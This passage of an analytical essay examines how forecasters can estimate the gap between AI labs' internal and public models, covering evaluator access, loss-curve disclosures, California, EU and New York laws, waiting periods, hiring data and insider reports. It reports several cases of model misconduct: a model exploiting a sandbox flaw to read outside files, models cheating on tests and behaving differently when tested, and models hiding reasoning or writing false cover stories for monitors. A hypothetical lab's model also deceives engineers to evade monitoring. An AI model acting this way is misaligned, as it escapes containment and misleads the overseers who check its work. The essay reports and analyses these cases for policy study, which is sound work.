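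The best way to separate these causes is to change one at a time. A tester would give the public model the same problems, prompts and tools as the internal one, then compare their scores at several budgets. Suppose Halden's public model solves 20% of a set of problems at $100 each and 30% at $1,000 each, while its internal model solves 30% at $100. The internal model's advantage would then equal a tenfold increase in the public model's computing budget. If the public model caught up once given the internal model's tools, the advantage would come from the tools.

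Labs seldom publish the full comparison, but partial comparisons are still useful. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model matched or beat Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task, so extra spending can't explain the improvement.

Outsiders could try a similar comparison on OpenAI's October problems, but they would need a model that wasn't trained on the solutions. Fable 5.1 would be suitable if it had no internet access, because its training data ends in June 2026. If it solved many of the problems with three hours of thinking, the October results would no longer imply much of a gap between OpenAI's internal model and the best public ones.

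### What outside testers see

Outside testers can make such comparisons before a release if the lab gives them enough access. METR tested the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 for its ability to automate AI research. Anthropic says METR's findings are consistent with its own view that the model was "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers. The card came out on the day of the release, 1 September, so it gave outsiders no advance warning.

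Anthropic ran most of the tests for that card itself. It gives outside evaluators different versions of a model, some trained to refuse harmful requests and some not. A forecaster needs to know which version an evaluator had, because refusals can make a capable model score badly. One partner did find evidence of ability when Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside.

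The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 5 before its release in July on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Together, the institute's tests and Anthropic's showed Opus 5 performing better than Opus 4.8 but worse than the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 had improved at finding software vulnerabilities but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. These results are evidence of a gap in cybersecurity capability between a public model and a restricted one.

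Some testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage caps. A rushed test tends to understate what a model can do.

Models have started to cheat on tests more often, and a score gained by cheating may be higher than the model's real ability. Models are also learning to recognise tests, and could behave differently in them than in ordinary use. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says that companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Testers may therefore hesitate to demand more time or to publish an unwelcome finding.

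METR's October 2026 assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic went deeper than an ordinary release test. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The greater access didn't guarantee a precise answer, because much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

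Anthropic's plan to admit outside evaluators widens the range of models that outsiders can learn about. Testers who see only models about to be released will miss models like Model 2, whose internal scores are public only because Anthropic chose to report them. The evaluators will come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. If they can publish what they find, they could date and measure a capability gap while it still exists.

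### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that every lab could calculate for released and unreleased models alike. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It comes from the model's loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

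Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a 40% chance has a perplexity of 2.5, so lower is better.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. He also published OpenAI's own figures, which show the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI also plotted one internal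 model, which Cotra and colleagues left out of their trend.

A forecaster could use such a chart to estimate the capability gap in months. If an internal model's loss were 0.03 below that of the best public model, the lead would be 2.3 months at the recent pace of improvement, but 16 months at the earlier pace. The trend is less certain than it looks because the chart uses release dates, and changes in the delay before release would distort the trend.

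On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). It includes Anthropic's loss curve and three objections to a limit based on loss.

His main objection is that loss measures only pretraining and therefore misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's models show a larger mismatch:

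| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If OpenAI had kept o3 secret and released GPT-4.5, the public model would have seemed 14 months ahead on loss, at the pace of progress at the time, even though the secret model scored 12 points higher on the capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also highlights the jump from GPT-4o to o3 and credits much of it to reinforcement learning.

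Kaplan also objects that a lab can shift a model's loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would understate its capability. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development.

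He also warns that a limit on loss would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This is a serious problem for a limit but a much smaller one for disclosure, because a lab that only has to publish its loss has no limit to get around.

Each lab measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two labs' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. But a lab can run its internal and public models on the same test, so regularly publishing the results would reveal part of the capability gap between them. It would reveal much more if labs also gave a capability score, said when each model was first used internally, and included every model that staff use for real work.

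Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on both loss and the capability index. This is strong evidence of a capability gap between Anthropic's internal and public models at the start of December. A forecaster who relied on the August risk report would have known only about Model 2, which was a modest step beyond the public models of its time.

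### How well the evidence holds up

A proof is very direct evidence of what an internal system can do in mathematics, but much less direct evidence of how much the system helps with AI research, where goals are vaguer and experiments take time. Charts like Kaplan's are better for estimating the overall gap between internal and public models because they put both on the same scale.

Neither kind of evidence helps much in estimating the share of compute that goes to research. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's estimated computing fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed that many operations in about two and a half days at 20% utilisation. An impressive internal model is therefore compatible with almost any division of the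 company's compute.

Labs can publish results quickly when they want credit. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents found it, and Anthropic included a November model in a chart on 4 December. But labs choose the timing and don't have to publish the next result or update the charts on any schedule, so a month without news should barely lower an estimate of the gap between internal and public capability.

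The published evidence covers few labs. OpenAI has published most of the mathematical results, and only OpenAI and Anthropic have released loss curves that include internal models. Google DeepMind also reported a gold-medal score at the Olympiad in July 2025, but that single result is weak evidence about its models in December 2026.

Labs can't easily fake a proof, because others can check it. In May 2026 outside mathematicians checked an internal OpenAI model's disproof of a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, and Lean can now check many proofs automatically. Labs can more easily distort how much computing time a proof took, how many attempts failed and how much people helped. Loss curves depend on tests that only the lab can run, but Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, which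 makes the disclosure somewhat more credible. A forecaster should treat a checked proof as a firm minimum for internal capability, and the size of any lead over public models as provisional until someone has tried those models with the same budget and tools.

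## Disclosures required by law

Labs can mostly choose whether to keep publishing proofs, loss curves and risk reports, but laws in California, the European Union and New York require some disclosures, at least from the largest developers. Most of what labs must disclose about unreleased models goes to officials in confidence, so regulators learn much more from these disclosures than forecasters do.

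### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) deals directly with internal use. It was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for reinforcement learning and any later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

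A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident such as an AI-run cyberattack. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office that it will follow another "reasonable schedule". The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them.

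The public gets a report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as this report. The law doesn't require the developer to say when staff first used the model, how much compute it took or whether the company has a better one.

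Even a limited release triggers the public report. If Claude Mythos Preview was above the compute threshold, Anthropic had to publish a report on 7 April 2026, when selected partners got access. Anthropic would not have had to publish one for Model 2, which it kept in-house.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual report on incidents, but the law doesn't provide for a similar report on the quarterly summaries.

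SB 53 also makes voluntary statements a little more credible, because it bans materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic spent on compute about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A lawsuit could make internal documents public, but probably long after they had stopped being useful for forecasting.

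The compute threshold may be a bigger weakness than the secrecy. Anthropic's chief architect says most Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold. If his count includes reinforcement learning, SB 53 doesn't require risk reports for most of Anthropic's recent models, although the exceptions may well be the most capable ones. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year from 2027.

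### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Labs plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training has finished.

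These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's maximum would be about $138 million, based on its 2025 revenue.

The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model they put on the EU market. The report covers the model's capabilities and risks and how the developer has used it, including any use in developing other models. The public may see a summary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with SB 53, which requires developers to publish their reports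 instead of sending them directly to regulators.

It is debatable whether the EU AI Act covers a model that never goes on the market. On a narrow reading it doesn't, because the Act applies to developers that place models on the EU market and exempts research and development before that point. On a broader reading, developers must notify the Commission once a model reaches the compute threshold, which usually happens long before anyone can buy it. If developers gave notice only at launch, the Commission would have little time to prepare.

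A third possibility, based on the Act's preamble, is that a developer's own use of a model can count as placing it on the market, unless the use is purely internal, isn't essential to providing a product to others and doesn't affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that the work Anthropic's staff did with Model 2 was essential to its products, while Anthropic could reply that it would have sold much the same products without the model. The preamble guides interpretation but can't create a duty by itself, so the narrow reading seems safer for forecasting.

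The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. An unfamiliar name on that list would be a useful signal that a lab has a model it has not launched, but the absence of such a name would be little evidence that no lab has one.

### New York's RAISE Act and the threat of federal override

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it had produced no required disclosures by early December 2026. The agreed version requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and issue annual reports.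 Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the rewrite follows SB 53 so closely, information about internal use will probably reach the New York office but not the public.

Congress could override both state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The bill would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, but it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That ban could well cover California's requirement for quarterly summaries. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would also override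 state AI laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models.

Neither draft had settled the question of preemption by the end of November, when Dario Amodei still called it "hotly debated". He wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees for frontier AI but would accept federal override of state law on matters such as deepfakes and content labelling.

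### One unreleased model under the three laws

Suppose Halden, the invented lab, is a large developer selling in California, New York and the EU. On 1 February 2027 it starts training a model, which will take 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Staff begin using the model on 1 May. On 10 June Halden discovers that the model has deceived engineers to get around their monitoring, seriously enough to count as a critical safety incident. Halden never releases the model.

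| Rule | What the regulator learns | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | The model will pass 10²⁵ operations, if the Act covers it | 15 February 2027 at the latest | Possibly its name, on a list |
| RAISE Act incident report | The incident | 13 June 2027 | At most, something in an annual report |
| SB 53 incident report | The incident and its link to internal use | 25 June 2027 | Anonymised information in the next annual report |
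| SB 53 quarterly summary | Halden's assessment of the risks of internal use | About the end of July 2027 | Nothing |
| SB 53 release report | Nothing | None | Nothing |

Halden could use the model as its main research tool for a year without the public learning its name. If Halden had used only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, California would require nothing for this model, and neither would New York under the agreed definitions, but the model would still exceed the EU threshold.

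If Halden instead gave the model to a few business partners on 1 August, it would have to publish a report under SB 53 that day. Outsiders would then learn of the model, 92 days after staff started using it. Halden wouldn't have to disclose that delay, so forecasters would learn only the end date of the release lag from the required report.

### Proposals to report more

Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require labs to disclose information about their most capable internal systems, including how they use and protect them. They also suggest that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models that labs voluntarily submit before release, should start testing earlier in development. A disclosure requirement would be most useful for estimating the capability gap if labs had to run their best internal and best public models on the same tests and report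 both scores.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a federal law that would require labs to assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally. This would give a regulator a dated record of first internal use, the fact most often missing from estimates of the release lag. The public would learn of serious incidents, but it is unclear whether the proposal would also make the assessments public.

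Amodei also proposed in September that labs give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators. Six AI companies also signed a White House accord in September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary too, so a company could drop its commitments without breaking the law.

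An evaluator who watches researchers work could notice a new model within days and see which jobs use it. Forecasters would benefit only if the evaluator could publish these findings, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's October assessment suggest that a lab might withhold some of them.

A rule requiring labs to report their compute by use, along the lines Chan and colleagues propose, would reveal the research share more directly than any of these. Efforts to slow AI development might also lead to such a rule. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favours caps on the compute labs spend on AI research. To enforce such a cap, a government would need to know how each lab divides its chips.

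A cap would also change the incentive to misreport. A lab can make its gross margin look higher by counting ambiguous compute as research, but under a cap it would have reason to count the same compute as customer inference. If Halden reported research at 65% in its accounts and 50% under a cap, the true share would probably lie between the two.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's most novel proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a lab would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially.

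Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and the group generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A lab could weaken a real rule by making many small upgrades and calling none of them significant.

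Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the delay on itself, with an exemption for safety and security work. Amodei has said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if the critical stretch of self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the delays would total only 84 days.

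In the same announcement, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), which matters more for the capability gap. Parekh notes that the pause is to last until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve. Staff can use a new model for capabilities research 14 days after training ends, while the public waits indefinitely. A default lag of one to four months is therefore probably too short for Anthropic while the pause lasts.

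Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company is aiming for a higher standard of safety, not responding to an incident. The delay is weak evidence about Anthropic's research share, because experiments can continue. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

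Patel would require that the public have access to the model throughout Amodei's waiting period. Suppose Halden finishes training a model on 1 March and needs 40 days to prepare it for release. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, the model could help build its successor from 15 March. Amodei's proposed law would delay that to a date between 30 April and 30 May. Under Patel's amendment, a 90-day wait would start with the release on 10 April and end on 9 July.

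Patel's version would help forecasters most. By the time a model helped build its successor, outsiders would have been testing it for three months. A lab could still have a better model that it wasn't yet using for research, but the models speeding up its research would all be public. Under this version, Anthropic's pause on releases would also stop it from using new models to build their successors.

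The rule wouldn't remove every difference between staff and customer access. Patel accepts that public versions might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them to catch up. Outsiders would then have to estimate a model's value to researchers from its other abilities. Labs could also give their own copies far more computing time. A workable law would need to specify how widely available a model must be, or a lab could comply by releasing a version too expensive or too restricted for most people to use.

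### Trade secrets, security and misuse

Compute reports could show competitors when a lab is preparing a large training run. SB 53 addresses the general problem by letting developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A compute report could also protect secrets by, for example, rounding the research share to the nearest ten percentage points and publishing it six months late. Rivals would learn little about a current run, and forecasters could still see a move from 60% to 40%. However, the figures would be out of date, which matters when a lab's compute is growing fast.

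Reports on internal models could also help thieves choose a target. Delaney and Acharya point out that a country trying to reach the frontier would want to steal the newest internal models, because a model is already months old by the time it is public. Keeping the reports inside government reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Delaney and Acharya respond that officials can't help protect systems they don't know about. That is a good argument for telling a small, secure office which models exist, but a weaker one for giving that office technical details or for telling the public.

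Misuse is the main objection to Patel's amendment. Some people think labs' best models are already too dangerous to release, because a determined user could trick one into helping with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a lab with safeguards that weak shouldn't trust the model to build its successor either. In his view, the problems a lab must solve before releasing a model publicly are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor.

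His reply works better for some dangers than for others. If a lab can't tell whether its model is secretly sabotaging work, using the model to build a successor is reckless. But resisting malicious users is partly a separate problem. A lab may have a few thousand vetted employees, while a public model has to withstand millions of strangers, some of whom will spend weeks looking for a weakness. So a model could be acceptable for supervised research and still be unsafe to sell.

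There is also a case for a large gap. *Beware delaying public deployment* mostly opposes delays, but it considers a strategy in which labs keep public models well behind internal ones so that defenders can use the better models first. It warns that this would take discipline and cost a lot of money. A sudden jump in public capability later could also leave society less prepared than a series of smaller steps. Under Patel's amendment, a lab could still give defenders early access but couldn't use the model to build a successor in the meantime.

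### What regulators learn and what forecasters learn

California's quarterly summaries give regulators fairly direct evidence that a lab is using a powerful model internally, but they focus on the model's risks and don't have to compare it with public models. Forecasters see only the release reports, which give a firm date for the end of the lag between internal use and public release. None of the three laws requires a lab to tell anyone what share of its compute goes to research. The EU can ask how much compute was used to train a particular model, but that figure leaves out most experiments and all customer inference.

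Regulators may learn of an incident within days and of a risk assessment within about three months. The public has to wait for the model's release, which may never happen, or for an annual report that doesn't name the labs.

The laws cover companies that disclose little voluntarily, such as xAI and Meta, so officials see more than forecasters can learn from voluntary risk reports. California's law doesn't cover models below 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's, on the narrow reading, doesn't cover models that never reach the market. Because of these gaps and the confidentiality rules, the lack of a public report is almost no evidence that a lab has no better model internally.

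Legal penalties make a lab less likely to lie in its disclosures, but it still writes its own assessments. Regulators may be able to question the lab or compare one quarter's summary with the next. Forecasters can compare a lab's published safety framework with its later behaviour, since SB 53 requires the framework to cover decisions to use a model extensively in-house. If a lab rewrites that part, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A sudden rewrite is weak evidence of a new internal model, but it could appear well before a release report.

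## Hiring and accounts from insiders

Outsiders can see whom a lab is trying to hire, and they sometimes hear what its employees think of models the public can't use. Job advertisements are mostly evidence about the research share, while employees' accounts are mostly evidence about the capability gap.

### What the job counts show

A lab that plans to expand its research usually needs more researchers, so its job postings could change before its spending does. The most careful recent count is in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), which analysed the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. "Go-to-market" roles are sales and related jobs, including technical roles that help customers start using AI.

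| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of go-to-market), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The percentage of a lab's vacancies that are in research can't be used to estimate research's share of its compute spending. Research made up 12% of Anthropic's vacancies in a half-year when it apparently accounted for more than two-thirds of the company's compute spending.

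Job openings are more useful for spotting new projects. In March Anthropic was looking for data centre engineers and three lawyers to negotiate data centre contracts, about six months before it began signing leases for its own dedicated sites. OpenAI had 21 openings in chip development. Anthropic was also hiring people to build environments for reinforcement learning, which suggests that this research was growing but doesn't show how many chips it used.

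Other counts give different numbers. getchime.co's *Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring GTM roles*, a vendor's count from June 2026, puts sales at about 20% of Anthropic's openings. Sales hiring probably hadn't dropped by a third since March. The two counts may define sales differently, since Denain and Hutcheson's figure would also have been 20% without the staff who help customers adopt AI. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* covers Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, and finds 25 openings for "forward deployed engineers" at OpenAI and 2 at Anthropic. Counting by title can exaggerate such differences, because Anthropic may advertise similar work under names like "solutions architect".

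None of these counts is good enough to estimate what share of a lab's hiring is for research. DeepMind's vacancies are the hardest to interpret because Google's existing sales organisation sells Gemini. Research would look like a large part of DeepMind's hiring even if Google were adding thousands of salespeople elsewhere.

### Why hiring says little about compute

The number of vacancies on a given day depends on how long they stay open:

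$$\text{open roles} = \text{roles posted per month} \times \text{months each stays open}$$

Suppose Halden, the invented lab, posts ten sales jobs a month, which take one month to fill, and two research jobs a month, which take six months to fill. On any given day it has ten sales vacancies and 12 research vacancies. Research is 55% of its vacancies but only 17% of its hires.

Some real vacancies stay open far longer. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a small job tracker's record, shows 749 open roles at OpenAI on 21 August 2026. The oldest, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been up for 3.2 years. OpenAI might have hired nobody through that listing, or a whole team. Denain and Hutcheson make the same point about a "Research Engineer" advertisement, which could produce one hire, ten or none.

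Profiles on sites such as LinkedIn cover people who actually have the jobs, but their titles still may not show what kind of work they do. OpenAI and Anthropic both use "member of technical staff" for researchers and for engineers who build products. People also update their profiles late or leave out what they work on.

Company headcounts are firmer, but they rarely separate researchers from other staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Fortune (2026) relays a March Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 staff to 8,000 by the end of the year, hiring largely in product development, engineering, research and sales. Epoch AI warns that reported staff counts for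 both companies are sporadic and can be months old when published.

Even a perfect headcount would miss much of the growth in research, because compute per employee is also rising at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's staff grew about 2.7-fold a year over that period, while its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. OpenAI planned to increase its staff by 78% in a year when it expected to triple its compute spending.

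Sales teams grow with the number of customers. If Halden has 400 researchers among 1,000 staff and hires 600 salespeople, researchers fall from 40% of its workforce to 25%, though its research share may not change.

AI agents further weaken the link between job postings and research activity. OpenAI says its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments as they use agents more, so a lab can now expand research by giving agents more compute instead of advertising jobs. A fall in research vacancies could now mean either that a lab is cutting back or that agents are doing work it would otherwise have hired people to do.

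### The warnings of November 2026

Employees can describe things that job advertisements leave out. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely.

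The sources gave several reasons. They said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that models trained by reinforcement learning were getting better at earning rewards by cheating, including by getting round safety guardrails. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully".

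Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only, which would turn a months-long delay in release into an indefinite one. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Mills doesn't say how much more powerful the models were. The sources supplied no test scores, no comparison with a named public model and no date when staff began using the new ones. It's also unclear how many of the sources had used the models themselves or how many worked at each company, and some worked at neither. Even if all of them had been employees, two dozen people would be about one in 400 of the two companies' combined staff, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. The report is therefore weak evidence of how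 many insiders held these views, though it is good evidence that some did.

Some public facts support the sources. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Sam Altman as saying OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

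The companies' replies didn't address the size of the gap. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. A company with no better model in-house could easily have said so, but companies often decline to discuss unreleased products, so the omission is only slight evidence for the sources' claim.

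Ten days later, Kaplan published stronger confirmation in an Anthropic chart that showed a November model well ahead of Fable 5.2. The chart supports the sources' account of Anthropic's capability gap, but not the claim that its models can never be released safely. The evidence for OpenAI is older. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported a gap between Astra and an unreleased model, but GPT-6.2 Astra may have closed it since.

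### Insiders who said the gap was small

In mid-2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune in an interview that the models in OpenAI's labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. Willison posted a fuller version of the quotation on 9 July 2024. In *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*, The Decoder took her remark to mean that no major leap was imminent.

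That conclusion was wrong within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which reasons at length before answering. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 essay from an AI safety organisation, says that o1 was much better than earlier models in some areas and that OpenAI had kept it secret for ten months. If so, OpenAI already had it when Murati spoke. She may have been talking about general ability, or "that far" may have allowed for a considerable gap. Either way, a named executive with full access gave an answer that misled at least some readers.

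A similar claim circulated in June 2025. The forum post *OpenAI staff member verifies that current public models are nearly cutting-edge technology* attributes it to an OpenAI employee but doesn't name the person or link to the original remark. Without the exact words, nobody can check whether the employee meant all models or only those nearly ready for release. A month later, OpenAI announced its gold-medal Olympiad score, from a model it planned to withhold for months.

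In an essay, Redwood Research makes the narrower claim that lab staff no longer learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders do, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them. However, outsiders can know what a model does long before they can use it. Anthropic told the public about Mythos Preview's abilities 42 days after staff first used it, but the public waited 105 days for a model as good. So the essay could be right about what outsiders know and still be a poor guide to the gap between the models staff and the public can use.

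### A rumour without a source

In January 2025 several anonymous social media accounts claimed to belong to OpenAI insiders. They hinted that the company had just finished training a model whose abilities surprised and frightened its researchers, and they linked it to "Innovators", the fourth stage on OpenAI's scale of progress towards AGI. After the press reported on GPT-4b micro, a specialised OpenAI model for biology, the accounts began to say that the model they had described had also made a breakthrough in health and longevity. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, complained about vague hype.

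The rumour's basic claim was almost certain to be true in some sense, since large labs nearly always have unreleased models. A genuine insider could have made the more specific claim about longevity before the news story, but it appeared only afterwards, so its resemblance to GPT-4b micro didn't confirm the rumour.

The anonymous accounts' claims should not have changed a forecaster's estimate of OpenAI's capability gap. Outsiders could have checked the claims later if the accounts had given a model's name, a test score and a release date in advance. Even then, one correct prediction wouldn't prove much, because an anonymous account can make many guesses and delete the wrong ones.

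### How to weigh an insider's account

Several sources are better than one only if they know different things. If each independent account is *L* times as likely when the gap is large as when it is small, then *k* of them change the odds as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times L^{k}$$

Suppose a forecaster gives Halden a 30% chance of having a large gap, and each account is twice as likely if the gap exists as if it doesn't. One account raises the chance to 46%, and three independent accounts raise it to 77%. With 24 independent accounts, the gap would be practically certain. But if all 24 people had heard about the same demonstration from the same engineer, their accounts would count as one, and the chance would be only 46%.

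Readers usually can't tell whether a report's sources overlap, though reporters sometimes can. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a single unnamed source on researchers' "real concern" about safety. The November report had 24 sources, which makes it much less likely to rest on one person's grievance or misunderstanding. Its sources still shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations, because colleagues talk to each other and read the same internal documents.

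An account also deserves more weight if it contains details that could turn out to be false. An insider who calls an internal model "far more powerful" could be describing almost any improvement. It would be much riskier to invent a claim like "It scores 12 points above our best public model, and staff got it on 3 November."

Motives are harder to judge, because employees who want a slowdown and employees who own shares both have a reason to exaggerate how powerful the unreleased models are. Outsiders have been suspicious of such claims since February 2019, when OpenAI called its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says that much of the industry did not take that claim seriously. Mythos Preview was taken more seriously in 2026 because Anthropic could point to thousands of software vulnerabilities that the model had found.

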